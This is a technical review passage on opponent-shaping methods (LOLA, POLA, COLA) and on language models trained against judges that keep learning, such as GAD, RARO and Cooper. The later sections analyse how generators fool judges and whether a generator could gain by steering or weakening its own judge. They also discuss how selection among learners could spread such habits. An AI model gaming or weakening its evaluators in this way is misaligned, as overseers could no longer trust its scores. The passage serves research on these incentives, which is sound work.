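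POLA, a method from Zhao and colleagues, penalizes changes in behaviour instead of changes in parameters. Each player chooses the policy that minimizes its loss plus a penalty on the distance from its old policy, and assumes that its opponent does the same. Zhao and colleagues proved that equivalent policies then lead to equivalent updates, provided each minimization has a single solution. Exact solutions are usually impractical, but players using approximate versions of POLA learned to reciprocate cooperation more reliably than players using LOLA, including when they relied on fitted models of their opponents.

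POLA makes the prediction independent of an arbitrary choice of parameters, but the prediction can still be wrong, because a real discriminator that takes gradient steps learns differently depending on that choice.

### What a short simulation leaves out

Even if the generator models each discriminator update perfectly, the surrogate loss includes only $K$ updates. It leaves out everything the discriminator learns later and any future changes to the generator.

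In the earlier example with friction, ten simulated steps left 12% of the error caused by the discriminator's lag. In a direction with a hundredth of that curvature, the same ten steps would leave 98%, and reaching 12% would take about 1,050 steps (calculated for this reference). A short simulation therefore captures what the discriminator learns quickly but misses most of what it learns slowly.

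Research on tuning training settings has found that short simulations can seriously distort the result. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) tuned learning rates to minimize the loss after a short simulated training run. Even with 100 simulated steps, the chosen learning rates were too small by several orders of magnitude. Small learning rates quickly reduce the noise in the loss, whereas the benefits of larger ones take longer to appear. By analogy, a short simulation could favour generator changes that help within $K$ updates over better ones that take longer. Very short simulations can also be worse than none, as with the colours of generated digits at $K = 1$.

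Longer simulations don't always help. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) compared short simulations with ones that covered a whole training run, which was deliberately kept short. Full-length simulation clearly improved the final results on small datasets with 200 training steps, but made much less difference over 1,000 steps on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) found that longer simulations in reinforcement learning can make gradients noisier, though less biased.

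*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) presents a way to remove the bias without one long simulation. The method divides a long training run into short segments and estimates gradients with evolution strategies, which randomly change the parameters and compare the resulting losses. The persistent version carries correction terms from one segment to the next, so the gradient estimate includes the later effects of a change made early in the run. It uses little memory and doesn't need to differentiate through the updates.

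The method can't be applied directly to an unrolled GAN, which discards its simulated discriminator after every round and so has no long run of updates to divide. *Meta-Value Learning* (2023) extends the horizon differently, by training a model to estimate the discounted sum of a player's returns over all future updates. This approach accounts for the player's own learning as well as the opponent's.

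### When both players look ahead

In an unrolled GAN, only the generator looks ahead, so it correctly models the discriminator as a naive learner. Metz and colleagues suggested that the discriminator could also unroll the generator. Each network would then be wrong to model the other as naive.

The "tandem game" of Letcher and colleagues shows how much this can cost. Two riders face opposite directions on a tandem bicycle and push on the pedals with forces $x$ and $y$. Their losses are

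$$L_1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L_2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y$$

The squared term penalizes them for working against each other, while the other terms reward each rider for pedalling forwards. Naive learners settle where $x + y = 1$, and their average loss is 0. If both riders use LOLA with a learning rate and look-ahead rate of $\alpha$, they settle where

$$x + y = \frac{1-2\alpha}{1-4\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, $x+y$ is $4/3$, so the riders' average loss, $(x+y)^2 - (x+y)$, is $16/9 - 12/9 = 4/9$. Letcher and colleagues found the same average over 300 runs, while SOS, which reduces the shaping term when it conflicts with LookAhead, averaged 0. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the average LOLA loss would be 6, and at 0.25 or above the riders would keep pushing harder forever (both calculated for this reference).

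Each LOLA rider pushes harder because it predicts that the other will ease off in response. This prediction is correct against a naive learner. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a LOLA rider paired with a naive one eventually lowers its own loss by 0.05 per step and raises its partner's by the same amount, without limit (calculated for this reference). The update rule therefore greatly benefits the rider using it when the other is naive, as it assumes, but harms both riders when that assumption is wrong.

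One remedy is to model the opponent as a LOLA player, but if the opponent does the same, that model is wrong too, and each further correction fails in the same way if both players make it. Foerster and colleagues tested the first correction in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. A second-order player, which correctly modelled its opponent as LOLA, lost 1.17 per round and its opponent lost 1.14, whereas two ordinary LOLA players lost only 1.04 each.

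The regress doesn't always converge. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, starting from $x = y = 0$, a naive player's first step is 2, a LOLA player's is 6 and a second-order player's is 14. Under Willi and colleagues' formula, the step roughly doubles with each further order.

Their method, COLA, looks directly for a pair of updates that predict each other correctly. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the players' updates, they must satisfy

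$$f_1 = -\alpha\nabla_1\, L_1(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + f_2), \qquad f_2 = -\alpha\nabla_2\, L_2(\theta_1 + f_1,\; \theta_2)$$

Both updates depend on both players' parameters, so each gradient accounts for how the other player's update would change. COLA represents $f_1$ and $f_2$ with neural networks. It samples many pairs of parameters and trains the networks to reduce the difference between the two sides of each equation. The trained networks supply the players' updates. This works even in some games where the regress diverges, and it never needs more than second derivatives.

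Researchers had suspected that LOLA's inconsistent assumptions caused its failure in the tandem game, but Willi and colleagues proved that consistent players can also move away from the game's stable solutions. At a look-ahead rate of 0.1, the regress converges to a limit with an average loss of 0.20 (calculated for this reference). Correct mutual prediction therefore removes about half of LOLA's loss. The rest remains because both players are still trying to shape each other.

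The COLA paper also corrects a claim about competitive gradient descent. Schäfer and Anandkumar had written that a series expansion of their update recovers higher-order LOLA, which would have given a simple formula for the limit of the regress. Willi and colleagues proved that it instead recovers higher-order LookAhead, which has no shaping. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma with a high look-ahead rate, COLA came close to the best total payoff, while competitive gradient descent still defected.

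Willi and colleagues say that competitive gradient descent addresses the inconsistency in zero-sum games, but by their own equations it doesn't fully do so even in the bilinear game. At a rate of 0.1, it shrinks the squared distance by 1.0% per step, while the consistent updates shrink it by 2.9% (calculated for this reference). Willi and colleagues left scaling COLA to GANs for future work.

### When the update rule is hidden

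Some later shaping methods still assume full access to the opponent's learning algorithm, rewards and gradients, including the one proposed in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024). Theorists have recently studied how much of this access a player can do without.

In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) study a player who doesn't know the learner's payoffs. The player knows only that the learner has "no regret", meaning that over a long game it does about as well as the best fixed action would have done. The player wants the best average payoff it could get by committing to one fixed strategy and letting the learner adapt. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove that no method can guarantee this payoff, even if the player knows that the learner's payoffs are one of two possibilities. The player can achieve it if it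 knows the type of gradient method the learner uses and the step sizes, because it can then infer the learner's payoffs from how the learner's strategy changes.

If the player knows the payoffs but not the rule, it can try to identify the rule from a list of candidates. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) considers rules that respond to how often the player chose each action in the last $m$ rounds. Identifying the right rule can take a number of rounds proportional to $m$ times the number of candidates. The paper proposes a method that balances exploration against immediate payoff and guarantees about half the best possible payoff in a long enough game.

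Exploration has another drawback when the opponent learns from it. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) describes a game in which an opponent becomes less likely to make a mistake each time it reaches the same position. A player can discover the mistake only by playing to that position, which helps the opponent correct it, so past wins overstate the chance of winning again. An unrolled generator avoids this problem by experimenting on a copy of the discriminator. If it had no copy, every sample it tested could become training data for the real discriminator.

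Another approach is to learn in advance how to shape opponents. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network, DUOS, to update a player's policy using only that player's payoffs and the moves it observes. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds while the DUOS player cooperated in 16.4%. When the team replayed the games with the DUOS player using its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation depended on how the DUOS player's policy changed over time. The naive learner also learned faster than any DUOS had trained against, which suggests that DUOS can tolerate some error about its opponent's learning rate.

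DUOS scored higher in this game than versions of LOLA and POLA that used fitted models, even though those methods knew the opponent's payoffs. LOLA and POLA both beat DUOS in Stag Hunt, which it had not been specifically trained for. In the Coin Game, DUOS learned to make almost ordinary reinforcement-learning updates and showed no sign of shaping. It also had to play many simulated games against naive learners and other opponents before it could work without inside information.

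In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) showed that a small language model could shape its opponent's learning while seeing only the latest moves and a running count of past outcomes. The model updated its own parameters only after its opponent had learned from several episodes, so its training rewarded effects that took more than one update to appear.

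## Do language models trained against a learning judge face the same incentives?

Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models much like GANs. One model, the generator, writes answers to prompts, and a judge, acting as the discriminator, scores the answers and keeps learning from them. Many papers call the two models the policy and the reward model. As in a GAN, the generator's outputs change how the judge learns. But the generator's gradient leaves out almost all of this effect, so these systems lack the explicit incentive that unrolling creates. Selecting among several learners can restore that incentive.

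### Imitating a teacher from its text

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small open models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only its written answers. In their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), the small model is the generator. The judge starts as a copy of it, with an extra output that gives each answer a single score. It learns to score the teacher's answer $y_T$ above the generator's answer $y_G$ by minimizing

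$$L_D = -\log\sigma\big(D(y_T) - D(y_G)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squashes a number into the range from 0 to 1. R3GAN uses the same pairing loss for images.

The generator can't learn the way an image generator does. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, but text is made of discrete words, so the score has no gradient with respect to them. GAD instead uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. It samples eight answers $y_i$ to a prompt $x$ and turns each score into an advantage $A_i$ by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Leaving out some terms that limit how far the model can move, the generator then follows

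$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i\,\nabla_{\theta_G}\log p_G(y_i \mid x)$$

where $p_G(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the generator gives answer $y_i$. This makes above-average answers more likely. The scores enter as plain numbers, so the gradient doesn't pass through the judge at all, let alone through its next update.

For each batch, the generator updates first, using the current judge's scores, and then the judge trains on the same answers. The judge's update can therefore affect only later scores, so the generator's gradient has no shaping or anticipation term.

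GPT-4o graded the results on a scale where 50 means equal in quality to a reference answer. The largest student, with 14 billion parameters, scored 52.1, compared with 51.7 for its teacher and 50.6 for a student trained only to reproduce the teacher's answers. The method depended on both models starting from a similar level. Without warm-up training for the judge, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 instead of 50.8, slightly worse than with imitation alone.

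### Training the judge before it scores

In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) use a different order. Their judge trains on a batch that includes new answers, then scores those answers, so the reward already reflects the judge's update. The reward also includes a small part of the shaping effect, because an answer can change the judge that scores it. Capturing the whole effect would also require crediting each answer for how it changed the other answers' scores, which GRPO does not do. With 256 comparisons in each batch, one answer probably has little effect on its own score.

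Ma and colleagues tried to stop the judge from forgetting by filling half of each batch with comparisons from roughly the last 16 steps. In one run of 748 updates, the judge's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once, compared with six times under GAD. Average scores were 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than under GAD across two student models and three evaluators.

Old answers in the judge's training data also distort the reward. A fully trained judge scores an answer by the logarithm of how much more common it is from the teacher than in the generated half of that data. Suppose the teacher and the student both give answers of type A 80% of the time, but only 50% of the stored answers are type A. The judge then scores A 0.77 higher than the alternative (calculated for this reference), which pushes the student above 80%. The Dirac-GAN's generator overshot the data for a similar reason. Keeping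 only recent answers limits the problem.

### One model in both roles

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method in which a single language model is both generator and judge. As the judge, the model compares a generated answer with an expert's and either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. Both roles train with GRPO in the same batch. Because they share weights, an update to the generator changes the judge directly, and it also changes the answers the judge later trains on. The generator's gradient accounts for neither effect, because it uses the judge's verdicts only as rewards.

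The game is not zero-sum. In the mathematics tasks, the judge earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the generator earns 1 if the judge picks the generated one. In a tie, the judge earns 0.55 and the generator 0.6. If the judge can only guess, each averages 0.5 when it picks an answer, so both do better with a tie. The judge should declare a tie whenever its chance of being right is below 55% (calculated for this reference).

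Allowing ties also made it possible for training to fail. When the judge trained only on current answers, the generator cycled through tricks that temporarily fooled the judge. After about 300 steps the judge's reward began to oscillate severely, and eventually the judge called every comparison a tie. Every answer then earned the same reward, so the generator had nothing to learn from. Cai and colleagues prevented this by drawing half of the judge's comparisons from all past answers. Without the past answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4%.

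This resembles the cycling and forgetting in GANs, and ordinary updates are enough to explain both. With the remedy, rewards were stable in mathematics but still oscillated when the model wrote poetry.

### A judge of source and a judge of correctness

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate judge to estimate the probability that an answer came from a reference set. That probability is the generator's only reward. On four-digit multiplication, the generator reached 94.9% accuracy, about the same as the 93.8% it reached when a program checked its answers. Larger judges generally gave better results, whereas Ye and colleagues had found that a 3-billion-parameter student did worse against a 7-billion-parameter judge than against one its own size.

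The generator's reward and the judge's accuracy followed a sawtooth pattern. The reward rose when the generator found features that fooled the judge, then fell as the judge learned to recognize them. To keep the judge from getting too far ahead, Bou and colleagues skipped most of its updates while its recent accuracy was above a threshold. For their hardest task, writing abstracts for grant proposals, they also replayed old answers and scored new ones with a slowly changing average of the judge's weights. Training still fluctuated, but biomedical researchers mistook the real abstract for the generated one in 55% of comparisons, up from 44% before training.

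*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains the judge to recognize correct answers instead of identifying their source. A program finds a generated answer that is correct, and another language model rewrites it to reach a wrong conclusion. The judge learns to score the original higher. The generator's and judge's training objectives are compatible, since a generator that is always right can earn high scores from an accurate judge. The generator still supplies the judge's training examples, but a wrong answer that fools the judge never becomes one of them.

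Language models did much worse when the judge was frozen than when it kept learning. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 54.9% on five mathematics benchmarks before training, 58.0% after training with a learning judge, and 38.9% after training with a frozen one. Under a frozen judge, Ye and colleagues' student model began writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) after about 300 steps. Bou and colleagues used a frozen Claude model to reward research abstracts, and 125 of 128 ended up being about microplastics in Pacific oysters. Bou and colleagues' learning judge was a different model with a different form of reward, so freezing may not explain the whole difference.

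These failures resemble Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiment with frozen GAN discriminators. They involve no steering, because a frozen judge has no learning to influence.

Theory for these systems is still limited. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) analyses a related game between a generator and a reward model, and shows that training converges with regularization and an optimizer that extrapolates from past gradients. It leaves open whether training is stable at large scale.

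### Would steering the judge pay?

None of these generators has a reward that is exactly the negative of its judge's, so a shaping term could in principle remain even when the judge is fully trained. In the earlier example, where half of the real data are A and the generator makes 40% A, the shaping term for the non-saturating loss was half the size of the ordinary gradient. It would be about 1% of the ordinary gradient with the reward that Bou and colleagues use, and zero with GAD's reward (calculated for this reference).

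The result for GAD holds for any mix of answers. A fully trained judge's score is $\log p_T(y) - \log p_G(y)$ plus a constant, which GRPO removes by subtracting the group's average. Here $p_T$ is the teacher's distribution. The shaping term is the average effect of a change in $p_G$ on these scores:

$$-\sum_y p_G(y)\,\nabla_{\theta_G} \log p_G(y) = -\nabla_{\theta_G} \sum_y p_G(y) = 0$$

It vanishes because probabilities always add up to 1. But real judges are only partly trained, so a generator could still gain by steering one.

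### How selection can restore the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that selecting among learners can reward an effect that each learner's own training ignores. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learner changes the distribution of its own future inputs. They call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve performance but the learner doesn't learn it, and revealed if a change to the training method makes the learner learn it.

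In their main test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. A learner trained only on immediate reward should therefore defect, and with ordinary reinforcement learning it nearly always did.

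Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It ranked the learners only by their reward on the last step before each selection. Many learners now cooperated, especially when populations were large and selection was frequent, even though each one still trained only on immediate reward.

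The table shows why. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5, so selection favours the cooperator. A learner that has just switched to defecting earns 0.5, but only once. Selection can favour cooperators even when it happens after every step, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too.

Two control experiments separated this correlation from the effect of looking further ahead. An outer loop that maximized total reward over several steps also produced cooperation, but not when the interval was a single step. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, had no outer loop and still mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point. An outer loop is therefore not the only way to reveal the incentive.

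### Swapping environments

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then went to the next learner to arrive in that copy. In any copy, a defector earned 0.5 more than a cooperator would have, so selection favoured defection.

This "context swapping" reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, except with ten learners and selection at every step, where cooperation reached as much as 20%. This may be because selection quickly fills a small population with copies of the same learner, so a cooperator often benefits from its own copy's move.

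Swapping failed in a more complex simulation of news recommendation. Recommending an article increased a user's interest in its topic and affected how likely that type of user was to return. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Swapping didn't noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues considered it unsuitable here because the user populations drift apart, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another.

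### What selection could do to a generator and its judge

Suppose a developer trains many generator–judge pairs and regularly copies the generators that score highest with their own judges. A high score could mean the answers are good or the judge is weak. If a generator's habits helped make its judge weak, selection could spread those habits even though no gradient rewarded them. Ranking the generators with an independent judge would remove most of this advantage. Swapping judges between pairs might also help, but a judge that has learned from one generator's answers may score another's inaccurately, much as in the recommendation test.

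The language-model experiments described here don't test this, though they do involve some selection. Ye and colleagues, for example, kept the version of each student that GPT-4o rated highest, as long as its answers weren't too long. That could favour answers that exploit GPT-4o's flaws, but it gives no direct advantage to a student that weakened its own judge, because GPT-4o wasn't learning from the student.

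Later work offers little direct evidence. *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses Krueger and colleagues' results as examples of training that rewards effects beyond the current episode, but doesn't repeat the experiments. *Co-RL* (2026) comes closer to context swapping by having two different language models supervise each other. Both scored about 22 percentage points higher on a mathematics benchmark than models that rewarded themselves for agreeing with their own most common answer. Each model can still influence its own later rewards through what its partner learns. The experiment also had no outer selection loop.

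Other differences limit the comparison with GANs. GRPO estimates its gradient from a few sampled answers, so noise could hide a small shaping effect even if the reward included one. The earlier results on discretization drift assumed smooth losses and exact gradients, so they don't carry over directly to sampled text.

Many language models are also trained against a reward model that stays fixed throughout the run, so they cannot influence how it learns. If developers later retrain the reward model on the new model's answers, those answers do affect what it learns, but over a much longer cycle. Only a process that compares results across those cycles could reward a model for this influence.
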